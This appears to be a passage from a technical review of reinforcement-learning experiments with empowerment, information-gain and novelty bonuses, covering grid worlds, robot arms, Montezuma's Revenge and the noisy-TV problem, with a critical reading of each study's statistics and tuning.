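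When asked to make an extra-small star with newly added slots, 46% of the children and 81% of the adults chose the right slot on the second machine. Choosing at random among the three machines would have been right 33% of the time. Asked which machine they would keep for making new things, 49% of the children and 75% of the adults chose the second. In a further study with 66 children and 60 adults, one machine let the user control the size of the stars and another their brightness, while the other feature varied at random. To make things bigger, 73% of the children and 80% of the adults chose the machine that controlled size.

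Most of these questions gave participants a goal, and control was the sensible way to reach it. The question about which machine to play with comes closer to a test without a task reward. On that question, 59% of the adults still chose the second machine, but only 31% of the children did, and the children's choices were spread almost evenly across the three. Both groups chose the random machine more often for play than for work. Yiu and colleagues suggest that children may be especially sensitive to information gain, though the children's answers may just have been noisier. Older experiments they review give clearer evidence that infants like control itself. Babies smiled and cooed when their own movements reliably set off a mobile or lights, but not when the same effects occurred regardless of what they did.

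## Experiments that add an empowerment bonus to a task reward

An agent rewarded only for empowerment may do something useful by coincidence. Adding an empowerment bonus to a task reward allows a more direct test of whether it helps, because experimenters can compare how much training the agent needs with and without the bonus.

### Grid worlds with a sparse reward

Massari, Biehl and colleagues (2021), in *Experimental Evidence that Empowerment May Drive Exploration in Sparse-Reward Environments*, tested an empowerment bonus in three small grid worlds. In each world, the agent receives a reward of 1 for a single event, which ends the episode, and nothing before that. In MultiRoom, the agent must pass through closed but unlocked doors to a goal in the third room. In DoorKey, it must find a key, unlock a door and walk to a goal behind it. In KeyCorridor, it must open one door to find a key,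 use the key to unlock a second door and pick up the ball inside.

All the agents used advantage actor-critic, a standard algorithm that trains one network to choose actions and another to predict the return. The plain agent received only the task reward. A "curious" agent also received a novelty bonus, equal to the error of a network that compresses and reconstructs the agent's observations. The empowerment agent had two networks that predicted the next observation, only one of which received the agent's action as input. Its bonus was the difference between their errors, which is large when the action strongly affects the next observation.

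This bonus is a rough substitute for the mutual information between one action and the next observation under the agent's current policy. Massari and colleagues need three assumptions to connect the two, and that mutual information is only a lower bound on one-step empowerment.

They trained each agent ten times in each world and recorded how many frames (single steps) it took for the average reward over eight episodes to reach 1. A run that never reached 1 counted as 10 million frames. The table gives the means in millions of frames, with the bonus weights.

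| World | Plain | Curious | Empowerment | Weight, curious | Weight, empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiRoom | 6.7 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.0002 | 0.0001 |
| DoorKey | 2.8 | 1.2 | 2.7 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| KeyCorridor | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.21 | 0.0001 | 0.0000125 |

In MultiRoom, the empowerment bonus cut the mean by a factor of ten, and the novelty bonus cut it by a factor of twenty. The plain agent's standard deviation was 4.3 million, which suggests that many of its runs failed and were counted as 10 million in the average. The factor of ten therefore depends partly on an arbitrary penalty for failure, but the agents with a bonus were clearly more reliable.

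In DoorKey, the plain agent and the empowerment agent each failed once. Excluding those failed runs, their means are about 2.0 and 1.9 million frames, compared with about 1.1 million for the curious agent. A faster result was therefore possible, but the empowerment bonus made little difference, possibly because its one-step horizon is too short to connect the key with the door.

Massari and colleagues report a gain in KeyCorridor with $p = 0.041$ on a one-sided test, but they chose the direction of the test after seeing the learning curves. A two-sided test would give about 0.08, so the evidence for the gain is weaker than reported.

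The researchers set the weights and the network sizes by hand for each world before the ten final runs. In KeyCorridor, the empowerment weight is an eighth of its value in the other two worlds. They describe their results as a hint that empowerment can drive exploration.

### Simulated robots with frequent rewards

Leibfried and colleagues tested their combined objective on simulated robots in the MuJoCo physics simulator. In three tasks, the agent balances or swings up a pendulum. In others, it moves a body such as the Hopper, the four-legged Ant or the Humanoid forward. Most of these tasks give a reward at every step, so even an agent without a bonus gets frequent feedback.

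Each version of the objective has its own learning algorithm. The "empowered actor-critic" uses a single policy for task reward and control, while "actor-critic with intrinsic empowerment" learns the bonus separately and adds it to the task reward of another agent, soft actor-critic. Soft actor-critic is a strong algorithm that already includes an entropy bonus.

Over ten runs per agent, both methods learned faster at the start on the pendulum tasks. The empowered actor-critic also had an early advantage in Ant, and the separate bonus helped soft actor-critic in Hopper and Humanoid. The empowered actor-critic did better than DDPG and PPO on almost every task. But neither method was consistently better than soft actor-critic without the bonus. Leibfried and colleagues say this is expected because control can conflict with the task, as it did in their second maze.

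The experiments used the same weights on every task, 10 for the task reward and 0.1 for the bonus, so the bonus had one hundredth of the task reward's weight. Initial experiments on two of the tasks, a double pendulum and a running robot called HalfCheetah, determined these values. The results therefore give some idea of how the bonus performs on a task it wasn't tuned for. For the robots where the bonus didn't help, the results can't show whether control conflicted with the task or the weight was wrong.

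The comparison with soft actor-critic has a similar weakness. Leibfried and colleagues used the algorithm's published settings except for the scale of the task reward, which they set to 10 to match their own methods. This scale determines the weight of the entropy bonus relative to the task reward, so the change may have helped or hurt soft actor-critic on particular tasks.

Leibfried and colleagues' main graphs show the highest score each agent had reached so far. Such a curve can never fall, so it hides any later collapse. It also makes an agent with more variable scores look better than a steadier one with the same average, because the highest of 100 independent measurements is typically about 2.5 standard deviations above the average. The researchers reduce this effect by averaging over 100 episodes before taking the maximum, and they also plot the scores without the maximum.

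Random variation between runs is another concern. Their soft actor-critic scored well below published results on HalfCheetah. Other researchers had found the same discrepancy and attributed it to random seeds.

### *Montezuma's Revenge*

Kumar (2018), in *Empowerment-driven Exploration using Mutual Information Estimation*, tested an empowerment bonus on *Montezuma's Revenge*, a game with very sparse rewards. The baseline was a deep Q-network, which estimates the return of each action and explores by making occasional random moves, and it never scored. With a bonus, weighted at 0.1, for the mutual information between the next action and the next screen, the agent consistently collected the rewards in the first room and got out of it.

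Kumar shows this as a learning curve but does not state the number of runs. Occasional random moves are also a very weak way to explore this game. The experiment tests no other bonus for comparison, so it cannot separate the benefit of rewarding control from the benefit of any frequent reward.

The details of the estimate are more open to doubt. It uses the Donsker–Varadhan bound, whose value has no upper limit, and a random network that reduces each input to 64 numbers. Kumar acknowledges that 64 may be too few for the game.

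### Robot arms

The evidence is stronger for robot arms that have to move an object. In *An Empowerment-based Solution to Robotic Manipulation Tasks with Sparse Rewards*, Dai, Xu and colleagues (2020) argue that the useful actions in such tasks have predictable effects. Knocking a box off a table leads to more unfamiliar states than lifting it does, so a novelty bonus may encourage the wrong behaviour.

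Their bonus is the mutual information between a single action and the next state of the object. They leave out the state of the robot because the arm could otherwise earn the bonus just by moving itself. Early in training, however, the arm rarely touches the object, so the network that estimates mutual information sees almost no examples of control. Dai and colleagues therefore begin with a curiosity bonus, based on the error in predicting the object's motion, and later switch to empowerment. The weight on curiosity is

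$$w = 0.5\,\big(1 - \tanh(200\,(e - 0.12))\big)$$

where $e$ is the average prediction error. The weight is 0.98 at an error of 0.11 and 0.02 at an error of 0.13. The switch thus happens quite suddenly, once the arm has begun to move the object around.

Dai and colleagues tested an empowerment bonus on simulated robots that had to lift objects. A Fetch robot had to lift a box, a cylinder or a sphere, and a more complex robot, the PR2, had to lift a box. The task reward was zero until the object left the table and then rose with its height. Each agent was run ten times on the Fetch tasks and eight times on the PR2. Without a bonus, the Fetch robot received almost no reward. With the empowerment bonus, the robots generally learned to lift sooner and higher than with curiosity alone or with a bonus for disagreement among five predictors. The advantage was larger for the cylinder and the sphere,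 which roll away easily. Only the empowerment agent learned to grasp the cylinder from above, while the curious agent knocked it over first.

They also compared the bonus with hindsight experience replay, a method that treats the outcome of a failed attempt as if it had been the goal. The task was to move a box to a target, which was on the table half the time and in the air the other half. Hindsight replay quickly reached about 50% success, but none of its ten runs got to 60%, probably because the arm had learned only to push. The empowerment agent learned more slowly, but in three of its ten runs it learned to lift the box and succeeded almost every time. This shows that the bonus can lead to a solution, but three successes against none do not establish that it does so more often than hindsight replay ($p = 0.21$ in a two-sided Fisher test).

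Several settings differed between tasks, including the size of the task reward, which was ten times as large for lifting the cylinder as for lifting the box or sphere with the same robot. With the bonus weight fixed at 0.01, this changes the balance between task reward and bonus as much as dividing the bonus weight by ten.

Dai and colleagues also chose a different estimator for each robot, based on the robot's performance. The variational lower bound was the most accurate of their three estimators on artificial data with known mutual information. But the Fetch robot performed best with another estimator, whose typical error on the hardest artificial data was over a third of the true value. A bonus may therefore help with a task even if it doesn't measure control accurately.

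#### Information shared by the gripper and the object

Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2021), in *Mutual Information State Intrinsic Control*, use the mutual information between the states of the agent and its surroundings. For a robot arm, these are the positions of the gripper and the object. They prove that this quantity equals the mutual information between the action and the object's position if actions and gripper positions correspond one to one.

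Without that condition, the measure can reward a robot for following a ball it cannot influence, because mutual information is symmetric and does not distinguish following the ball from moving it.

The tests used the Fetch robot, with five runs per agent. The table shows average success rates for two of the tasks:

| Reward | Pushing | Pick-and-place |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward alone | 11.7% | 4.2% |
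| Task reward and a bonus for reaching identifiable goals (DISCERN) | 21.2% | 4.3% |
| Task reward and the gripper–object bonus | 94.8% | 50.4% |

The DISCERN bonus also maximises mutual information, in its case between the state and the goal, but it hardly helped. The other bonus must therefore have succeeded because of what it rewards, not merely because it gave the agent an extra signal. Zhao, Gao and colleagues suggest that the arm learns from their bonus to interact with the object, which it has to do before it can move it. With a hand-designed reward for moving the gripper closer to the object, the arm approached the object but barely touched it.

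The bonus is highest while the gripper and the object move together and nearly zero when the gripper holds the object still. An arm that must keep the object at the target therefore gives up the bonus. This conflict did not prevent learning in the pushing task, and Zhao, Gao and colleagues did not measure how often it affected the arm.

They multiplied the estimated mutual information by 5,000 and then limited the bonus to between 0 and 1, so any estimate above 0.0002 earned the same bonus. They advise other users to scale the bonus until it is similar in size to the task reward.

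### Learning to use tools

A designer can reward control over one object instead of control over everything around the agent combined. Rasheed, Polani and Catenacci Volpi (2023), in *Leveraging Empowerment to Model Tool Use in Reinforcement Learning*, call this "object empowerment". They placed an agent in a 10-by-10 grid where it had to move a can to a waste bin, with a penalty of 1 for every step before it succeeded. The agent could push the can with its body, but had to walk around the can to push it in a different direction. With a tool called the picker, it could hold the can and turn with it. The quickest solution was to fetch the picker first, and it took 15 steps in total.

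The experiment compared three agents over ten runs each. The first had no bonus, the second had a bonus for five-step empowerment over the whole state, and the third had a bonus for six-step empowerment over the can. The first agent needed an average of 37,438 episodes to learn the task. The second needed 31,003, which is 17% fewer, and the third needed 28,841, which is 23% fewer.

The second agent picked up the tool and attached it to the can earlier than the third, but took longer to learn the whole task. Rasheed and colleagues suggest that it may have had trouble taking the can to the bin because empowerment over the whole state was low there. If so, the bonus helped with the early part of the task and hindered the end, a problem that Garg and colleagues designed their bonus to avoid. However, with ten runs per agent and this much variation, a difference of about 2,200 episodes could easily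 be due to chance ($p \approx 0.15$), and Rasheed and colleagues did not test their explanation by moving the bin.

The penalty of 1 per step also gave the agent a reason to finish the task rather than wait and collect the bonus. In the starting layout, whole-state empowerment was at most 7 bits. With a bonus weight of 0.09, this added at most 0.63 per step, so an agent that waited in the best cell still lost 0.37 per step.

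In a second experiment, the agent began holding either a picker or a broom. The picker gave it more control over the can, because the broom could only push. The bonus for control over the can reduced the training needed with the picker from 15,555 to 11,672 episodes, and with the broom from 52,872 to 37,658. Even without the bonus, the agent learned much faster with the picker, so the tool that gave more control was also better for this task. Rasheed and colleagues warn that this may not hold for other tasks, because the extra positions a tool can produce may not include the one the task requires.

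#### Choosing among several tools

*Object Empowerment-Driven Tool Selection in Reinforcement Learning*, a follow-up by Rasheed, Polani and colleagues, uses richer grid worlds with several tools. The agent receives a reward of 1 for achieving an objective and 0 otherwise. Before training, the method calculates each tool's average empowerment over the task-relevant object and selects the tool with the highest value. For the task of chopping down a tree, the method selects an axe over a pickaxe, a tin opener and a key.

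Agents with the empowerment bonus learned faster than plain agents in three tasks, with ten runs per agent in at least the first two. In one task, the agent had to destroy both a boulder and a door. The plain agent often got stuck at a lower score, for instance by learning to destroy only one of them. In another task, the agent had to push a boulder behind a locked door. The axe has no direct effect on the boulder, but with a seven-step horizon the empowerment calculation includes the axe's role in making the boulder accessible.

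The bonus in these experiments gives the agent a lot of information that the plain agent lacks. Rasheed and colleagues calculate empowerment exactly from the rules of the world and tell the method which object matters. They also choose the horizon separately for states with and without the tool. In the boulder-and-door task, they set the horizon to five steps for an agent without the wand because empowerment at that horizon peaks where the wand lies. The bonus directs the agent to the tool much as a hand-placed reward would.

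Rasheed and colleagues set the weight on the empowerment bonus to 0.0009 in the first two tasks. Standing next to the tree with the axe gives the agent 1 bit of empowerment, and chopping the tree takes three actions and earns 1 unit of reward. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the junction formula gives a threshold of about 0.01, above which the agent would prefer to leave the tree standing. The weight used is less than a tenth of this threshold. The researchers acknowledge that an agent with a very large weight might preserve its control over objects and never do the task.

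Their example of a door shows what such an agent might preserve. An agent that opens the door with a key can close it again, so it keeps 1 bit of control over the door. Destroying the door with an axe reduces this control to zero. Both methods get the agent through, but the bonus favours the key.

### Learned models and planning

Some methods use empowerment outside the usual learning of a policy. In *Towards Empowerment Gain through Causal Structure Learning in Model-Based RL* (Cao, Feng and colleagues, 2025), an agent learns a causal model of which parts of the world affect which others. The agent then explores to increase its empowerment, and the data it gathers improve the model. Finally, it learns the task with the help of a curiosity reward. A better task score could therefore come from the causal model, the exploration or the curiosity reward, and only a comparison that removes them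 one at a time can isolate the contribution of empowerment.

*A Unified Framework for Empowerment and Predictive Control* (Chung, Shah and colleagues, 2026) adds empowerment to model predictive control. At each step, the controller simulates many sequences of actions, carries out the first action of the best one, then plans again. The controller needs a model of the physics but does not learn a policy.

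Tiomkin and colleagues estimated empowerment around the path of an agent that does nothing, whereas Chung and colleagues estimated it around each candidate sequence. The controller multiplies this estimate by 0.0001 and adds it to the task reward along the same path.

The task was to swing up a pendulum, a pole on a cart or a double pendulum. The controller received a reward only when the pole was within 0.1 radians of upright (for the double pendulum, both links had to be upright). With the task reward alone, all four methods of generating candidate sequences failed on all three systems, because no simulated path reached the rewarded region. The next table shows the share of time spent upright after the swing-up phase, averaged over ten runs, first with empowerment alone and then with both rewards:

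| Method of generating sequences | Pendulum | Pole on a cart | Double pendulum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random shooting | 50% → 95% | 22% → 79% | 0% → 0% |
| Predictive sampling | 49% → 78% | 81% → 100% | 0% → 86% |
| Cross-entropy method | 59% → 100% | 76% → 99% | 3% → 46% |
| Path integral | 23% → 93% | 24% → 60% | 0% → 0% |

Combining empowerment with the task reward did better than empowerment alone in ten of the twelve cases, and both scored zero in the other two. With predictive sampling, the combination kept the double pendulum up 86% of the time, although neither reward worked by itself. This is strong evidence that the two rewards can complement each other, but the task was favourable because the upright position is also where the controller has the most control.

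A small change in the task could put the bonus and the task reward in conflict. When Chung and colleagues dropped a hopper on the ground with empowerment as its only objective, it recovered and settled into a crouch, which gave it more control than standing upright. If the task had been to stand straight, an empowerment bonus would have favoured crouching instead.

In these experiments, the method was also very sensitive to the planning horizon, and a longer horizon did not always improve the results. It needed many simulated sequences, often more than a controller with a carefully designed task reward needed.

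### Pretraining on empowerment before the task

An agent can also train on empowerment first and on the task afterwards. Because the bonus is absent during task training, it cannot change which policy is best, but the earlier training can still leave the agent with habits that take time to unlearn.

Zhao, Gao and colleagues compared adding the empowerment bonus during the task with pretraining the robot arm without a task reward. Arms that had first learned to move the object learned the task faster than arms that started from scratch, but adding the bonus during the task gave the best results overall. Pretraining with DIAYN did not help, because DIAYN rewards differences between skills and the arm seldom touched the object.

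They also tried transferring the reward instead of the policy. They trained a mutual information estimator on pick-and-place and used it, unchanged, to compute a bonus for new agents in pushing and sliding. These agents learned faster than agents without a bonus, but more slowly than agents whose estimator had been trained on their own task.

*Information-Theoretic Policy Pre-Training with Empowerment* (2025) tests the sequential approach on every possible goal in an environment. The pretrained agents consistently needed less data to learn each goal than agents without pretraining. Both groups learned with REINFORCE, a simple algorithm that makes actions more likely when high returns follow them. The benefit shrank when the empowerment horizon was short, and performance fell when the horizon was too long. The best length depended on the environment. Discounted empowerment, which combines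 short and long horizons, was much less sensitive to its discount factor than ordinary empowerment was to the number of steps.

Averaging over all goals makes sense if the agent does not know its task in advance. But the average may not show that the agent learns to reach some goals more slowly after pretraining, such as those in dead ends. The amount of data needed for the task also excludes the data used in pretraining. If pretraining takes a million steps and saves 100,000 on each later task, it reduces the total number of steps only if there are more than ten tasks.

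Pretraining methods based on control did poorly at first. In 2021, Laskin, Yarats and colleagues introduced the Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark (URLB), in which simulated robots practise without a task reward and then have a short time to learn a task. The control-based methods, which learn skills by maximising mutual information, did worse than methods that reward prediction error or varied states. Contrastive Intrinsic Control (2022), a later method from an overlapping team, did much better with a far larger space of skills and a reward for varied states. Part of the problem was therefore how the older methods represented skills. But the new method also rewarded varied states, so its success cannot be attributed to control alone.

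### Where the bonus helped

The following table compares the experiments in which the agent received the task reward and the bonus together. It omits Cao and colleagues' method, which uses the two at different stages.

| Study | Task reward | Without the bonus | Effect of the bonus | Settings chosen for each task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Massari and colleagues, MultiRoom | Sparse | Often failed | Large gain | Weight, network size |
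| Massari and colleagues, DoorKey | Sparse | Usually succeeded | No clear gain | Weight, network size |
| Massari and colleagues, KeyCorridor | Sparse | Succeeded quickly | Small, uncertain gain | Weight, network size |
| Leibfried and colleagues | Mostly frequent | Learned well | Early gains on some tasks | None |
| Kumar | Sparse | Failed | Agent left the first room | Only one task |
| Dai and colleagues, lifting | Sparse | Failed | Large gain | Task-reward scale, estimator |
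| Zhao, Gao and colleagues | Sparse | Mostly failed | Large gain | None listed for the arm tasks |
| Rasheed and colleagues, picker and broom | Cost for every step | Learned slowly | 17–29% less training | Weight, horizon |
| Rasheed and colleagues, several tools | Sparse | Learned slowly or partly | Faster learning | Weight, horizon, tool |
| Chung and colleagues | Sparse | Failed | Success in 10 of 12 cases | None listed for the weight |

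The largest gains came where the agent without a bonus seldom or never found the task reward. A sparse reward did not guarantee a large gain. KeyCorridor's reward is sparse, but the agent without a bonus found it within about 250,000 frames, which left little to improve. In DoorKey, that agent took much longer, and only the novelty bonus helped.

Control of an object seems to matter too. In the robot-arm experiments, the agent has to move a particular object, and the bonus rewards it for doing so. This makes the bonus less general than empowerment in its original sense, since a designer has to specify which part of the world matters. Dai and colleagues gave the two competing bonuses the same information, so that information cannot explain their whole result. The tool experiment compared control over the can with control over everything, but the difference was too small to be conclusive.

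It is harder to tell whether the benefit comes from rewarding control or from rewarding anything that gets the agent moving. The results for round objects and the failure of DISCERN suggest that it comes from control, but rewarding novelty did at least as well in two of the three grid worlds. Rasheed and colleagues acknowledge that their gains might come from adding any bonus, since they tested no others.

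None of these tasks was designed to require the agent to give up control, though the waste bin task comes closest. In the pendulum tasks, the task reward and the empowerment bonus favour the same position. The experiments therefore show more about how the bonus helps an agent find a reward than about how often it draws an agent away from one.

With few runs, modest differences between agents are hard to distinguish from chance. For the difference between two agents' averages to be significant at the 5% level in a two-sided test, it must be at least about 0.94 standard deviations with ten runs per agent, or about 1.46 with five. The jump from 4% to 50% in pick-and-place easily exceeds these thresholds, but many of the differences between competing bonuses may not.

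Tuning could explain some of the remaining gains. Apart from runs that switch off the bonus or the task reward, these studies report results at only one bonus weight for each task. The results don't show whether doubling that weight would have worked equally well or kept the agent from finishing the task.

Finding a weight for the bonus also takes training frames. In KeyCorridor, the bonus saved about 40,000 frames per run, but testing one other weight would take roughly 210,000 if the agent learned at the same speed. In MultiRoom, five trials at 670,000 frames each would together take half of the 6.7 million frames that the agent without the bonus needed on average.

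## Experiments with information-gain and novelty bonuses

In Massari and colleagues' grid worlds, a novelty bonus did at least as well as an empowerment bonus on two of the three tasks. Novelty bonuses also have a much longer experimental record, including several well-documented cases in which they distracted the agent. Information gain is better justified in theory because it fades as the agent learns, but nobody can calculate it exactly for a large neural network, so researchers approximate it.

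### Approximating information gain

A robot cannot list every way its world might work, or even count its visits to each state. *VIME* (Houthooft, Chen and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a simulated walker whose states and actions together have 26 dimensions. Dividing each dimension into ten bins gives $10^{26}$ combinations.

Their method trains a Bayesian neural network to predict the next state. An ordinary network has one number for each connection. A Bayesian network has a mean and a standard deviation, which also express how uncertain the agent is about that connection. The bonus is the change in these beliefs once the agent has seen what its action did:

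$$r_t^{\text{bonus}} = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(\theta;\phi_{t+1})\,\|\,q(\theta;\phi_t)\big)$$

Here $q$ is the probability distribution over the connection weights $\theta$, and $\phi$ contains its means and standard deviations. If an observation moves one mean by one standard deviation and leaves the standard deviations unchanged, the bonus is 0.72 bits. A move of a tenth of a standard deviation gives a hundredth of that.

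Another approximation trains several ordinary networks on the same experience and rewards disagreement between them:

$$r_t^{\text{bonus}} = \mathrm{Var}_i\big[f_i(s_t,a_t)\big]$$

where $f_i$ is the prediction of the $i$-th network. Suppose five networks put the chance that a door will open at 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. The variance is 0.08, and trying the door earns a bonus. For a fair coin that the agent has tossed many times, all five predict 0.5 and the bonus is zero. The weakness is that networks can agree and still be wrong, in which case the agent gets no bonus although it has more to learn.

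Learning progress is the improvement in the agent's predictions. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) traces the idea to work by Jürgen Schmidhuber in 1991. The recent version in *Beyond Noisy-TVs* trains a model to predict the next observation and a second network, $g$, to predict how large the model's error was before its latest update. The bonus is the difference between that and the model's current error:

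$$r_t^{\text{bonus}} = g(o_t,a_t) - \varepsilon_t$$

where $\varepsilon_t$ is the logarithm of the mean squared error. If the error falls from 0.4 to 0.1, the bonus is $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$. On static, the error stays the same on average and the bonus averages zero. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* includes a proof that, under certain assumptions, the information gain is at most a constant times this bonus. A small bonus therefore implies that the agent has learned little, but a large one does not guarantee that it has learned a lot.

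### Rewarding surprise and rarity

A prediction-error bonus rewards the agent for being wrong, whether or not it can learn to do better. In the Intrinsic Curiosity Module (ICM), a common version, the bonus is

$$r_t^{\text{bonus}} = \big\|\varphi(s_{t+1}) - \hat\varphi(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)\big\|^2$$

where $\varphi$ reduces an image to a short list of features and $\hat\varphi$ is the model's prediction of them. The features come from a network that learns to identify the agent's action from two successive images, much like the decoder in Mohamed and Rezende's estimate of empowerment. Researchers call them inverse-dynamics features. They should leave out anything the agent's actions do not affect.

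Random network distillation (RND), introduced by Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, rewards unfamiliar images. It uses a network $f$ with random connections that never change, and trains a second network $\hat f$ to copy its output on the images the agent sees. The bonus is the remaining error:

$$r_t^{\text{bonus}} = \big\|\hat f(s_{t+1}) - f(s_{t+1})\big\|^2$$

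The copy matches $f$ well on familiar kinds of image and poorly on rare ones. Because $f$ always gives the same output for the same image, the agent stops getting a bonus from a coin once it has seen both sides often enough. Static can provide a bonus for longer because it keeps producing images that the agent has never seen.

Pseudo-counts extend visit counts to images. A model estimates the probability $\rho$ of an image, and the estimate rises to $\rho'$ after training on that image once more. The pseudo-count is

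$$\hat N = \frac{\rho\,(1-\rho')}{\rho'-\rho}$$

and the bonus is $1/\sqrt{\hat N}$. If the probability rises from 1/100 to 2/101, the pseudo-count is 1, which is correct for an image that the agent has seen once in a hundred observations.

Information-gain and novelty bonuses overlap. Caron and colleagues note that a pseudo-count can also be read as information gain when the agent models only how often each observation occurs.

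### Gains on tasks with sparse rewards

Houthooft and colleagues tested VIME on three control tasks that give no reward until the agent succeeds. A car has to escape from a valley, a cart has to swing a pole upright, and the running robot HalfCheetah has to move forward five units. Over ten runs per agent, agents that explored by adding random noise to their actions almost never reached any of the goals, and VIME did significantly better. *Noisy Natural Gradient as Variational Inference* (2017) repeated the comparison with the same result, then replaced VIME's Bayesian network with one that represented uncertainty more accurately, which made exploration considerably more efficient on all three tasks. The learning algorithm was the same throughout, so the improvement probably came from the more accurate representation of uncertainty.

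VIME rewards an agent after it has come across something informative. In 2025, Caron and colleagues instead used a learned model to plan ahead, favouring action sequences likely to be informative about both the dynamics and the rewards. They report that this method substantially outperformed others on sparse-reward and purely exploratory tasks, although planning itself may account for some of the advantage.

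Prediction error has also helped agents find distant goals. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) tested an agent in a three-dimensional maze with nine rooms. The agent could step forward, turn 15 degrees left or right, or do nothing, and received 1 unit of task reward for reaching the room farthest from its start. It never found the goal without a prediction-error bonus, but with one it usually learned to reach the goal every time. The same team also added the bonus, with an untuned weight of 0.01, in five Atari games with sparse rewards, and scores improved in four.

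*Montezuma's Revenge* became the best-known test of these methods. Before 2018, the best agents without human demonstrations or access to the game's internal state found about half the rooms on its first level. The best agent trained with random network distillation (RND) often found 22 of the 24 rooms and occasionally finished the level. Even with no task reward, an RND agent found more than half the rooms, because collecting keys and opening doors led to unfamiliar places. Most of the RND experiments used 1.97 billion frames.

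The RND agent of Burda and colleagues estimated its future score and its future bonuses separately, then added the estimates. The score estimate stopped at the end of a game, while the bonus estimate continued into the next one. If the bonus estimate also stopped there, the agent might avoid a risky jump into a new room because dying would mean losing all its future bonuses. If the score estimate also continued, the agent could collect an early reward, die deliberately and restart to collect it again. Separate estimates also allow separate discount factors. With both rewards present, a higher discount factor for the score improved performance, while a higher one for the bonus hurt exploration.

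Later work suggests that the learner, as well as the bonus, limited RND's performance. Neural networks can become worse at learning new things as training goes on, which researchers call loss of plasticity. In *A Study of Plasticity Loss in On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an RND agent with a remedy for plasticity loss scored higher on *Montezuma's Revenge* than the standard RND agent across 20 runs. The learning-progress agent in *Beyond Noisy-TVs* began scoring within 20 million steps, while the other methods tested needed at least 40 million to reach comparable scores.

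### The noisy television

A television showing random pictures is the standard example of a distraction for a curious agent. Burda and colleagues put one in their maze and gave the agent an extra action that changed the channel at random. Learning slowed drastically, both with inverse-dynamics features and with features from a random network, but in long enough runs agents sometimes learned to reach the goal consistently.

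Inverse-dynamics features should make an agent ignore a television that it cannot affect. This fails when the agent has a remote control, because the features must then include the picture, since a change in the picture shows that the agent pressed the button.

*Curiosity-Critic* (2026) uses a simpler test, a 30-by-30 grid with a 200-pixel pattern in each cell. The patterns in half of the grid never change, while each visit to a cell in the other half produces a new random pattern. The best possible prediction of a random pattern has an average error of 7.07. After 35,000 steps, an agent with one of Schmidhuber's two early curiosity rewards had an error of 7.11 on the patterns that never change, so it had learned almost nothing about them. With the other reward, the error was 2.94.

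*Beyond Noisy-TVs* compares seven bonuses on a version of the car-in-a-valley task. In the noisy version, an extra action freezes the car and replaces the observation with random numbers. The table shows how many of 100 regions of the state space the agent visited, averaged over five runs.

| Bonus | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| Learning progress | 76.5 | 67.0 |
| Ensemble disagreement | 91.2 | 61.0 |
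| Distance in time from earlier states (EDT) | 82.2 | 53.5 |
| Learned distance between states (EME) | 89.2 | 32.5 |
| Random network distillation | 45.5 | 28.0 |
| Prediction error minus estimated noise (AMA) | 33.0 | 13.2 |
| Prediction error in inverse-dynamics features | 90.9 | 12.8 |

When noise was added, inverse-dynamics features went from nearly the best result to the worst, as expected from the argument about the remote control. Learning progress, which came fifth without noise, lost the least, but its lead over ensemble disagreement in the noisy version is well within the variation between runs.

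The pattern was similar in a three-room maze with 2,176 states, over ten runs. The learning-progress agent visited 1,434 states with a wall of static in the middle room and 1,340 with noise triggered by an action, more than any other method in each case. Without noise, EDT visited 1,276 states, slightly more than the learning-progress agent, which visited about 1,269.

The advantage partly carried over to tasks with a reward. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* tests *Space Invaders*, *Ms. Pac-Man* and *Up'n Down*, each with and without random pictures that appear when the agent chooses to do nothing. Learning progress had the best score in four of the six cases. Noise reduced its score by less than 5% in every game. EME was the best method on ordinary *Space Invaders*, but its score fell to zero with noise.

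### Danger that stays novel

A novelty bonus can distract an agent even without random noise. Burda and colleagues observed that once their RND agent had collected the rewards it could reliably obtain in *Montezuma's Revenge*, it kept returning to dangerous objects, such as a moving skull that it jumped back and forth over. They attribute this to the rarity of such situations in the agent's experience, since they are hard to reach and survive. In a plot of the bonus over one episode, twelve of the marked peaks occur when the agent loses a life or narrowly escapes an enemy.

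When two players are rewarded only for curiosity, they can learn to prolong rallies instead of trying to win them. Burda and colleagues trained both sides of *Pong* on prediction error alone, and the rallies became so long that they broke the game's emulator.

The same study shows why such conflicts can be easy to miss. With inverse-dynamics features and no task reward, agents outscored random play in 75% of Atari games. In *Breakout*, breaking bricks creates less predictable patterns, and losing all lives brings back the familiar opening screen, so a curiosity bonus rewards playing well. Burda and colleagues suggest that game designers deliberately guide players towards novelty. Curiosity may help an agent less in tasks that were not designed this way.

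#### How rescaling can stop a bonus from fading

The size of a raw bonus varies greatly between tasks and stages of training, so designers often rescale it. Rescaling can remove an attractive property of information gain, which is that the bonus shrinks as the agent learns. VIME divides each bonus by an average of recent median values. If all the raw bonuses fall to a tenth of their size, the divisor soon falls by the same factor, and the agent earns as much for a typical step as before. Houthooft and colleagues argue that differences between steps still disappear once the network has learned everything. But a roughly equal bonus for every step can still give the agent a reason to delay reaching a goal that ends the episode.

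*Adventurer* (Liu and Liu, 2025) rescales a novelty bonus that is based on how poorly a network reconstructs an image. It subtracts the average novelty, adds the average task reward and divides by the standard deviation of novelty. While the task reward is zero, the bonus therefore has an average of about 0 and a standard deviation of about 1, however familiar the world has become. The limits on how much task return can be lost to information-gain and visit-count bonuses do not apply to bonuses rescaled in these ways.

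### Noise and control

Static gives an agent no empowerment, so an exact empowerment maximiser would avoid it. The bonus in Massari and colleagues' experiments approximately reproduces this behaviour, because static raises both of the bonus's prediction errors equally and its effect cancels out on average.

The television with a button for a random channel is a less obvious case. The agent cannot choose the picture, but it can choose whether the picture changes. If there are 30 equally likely pictures and the agent can only press the button or wait, it has about 0.9 bits of empowerment. This is less than 1 bit because pressing the button sometimes brings up the same picture again.

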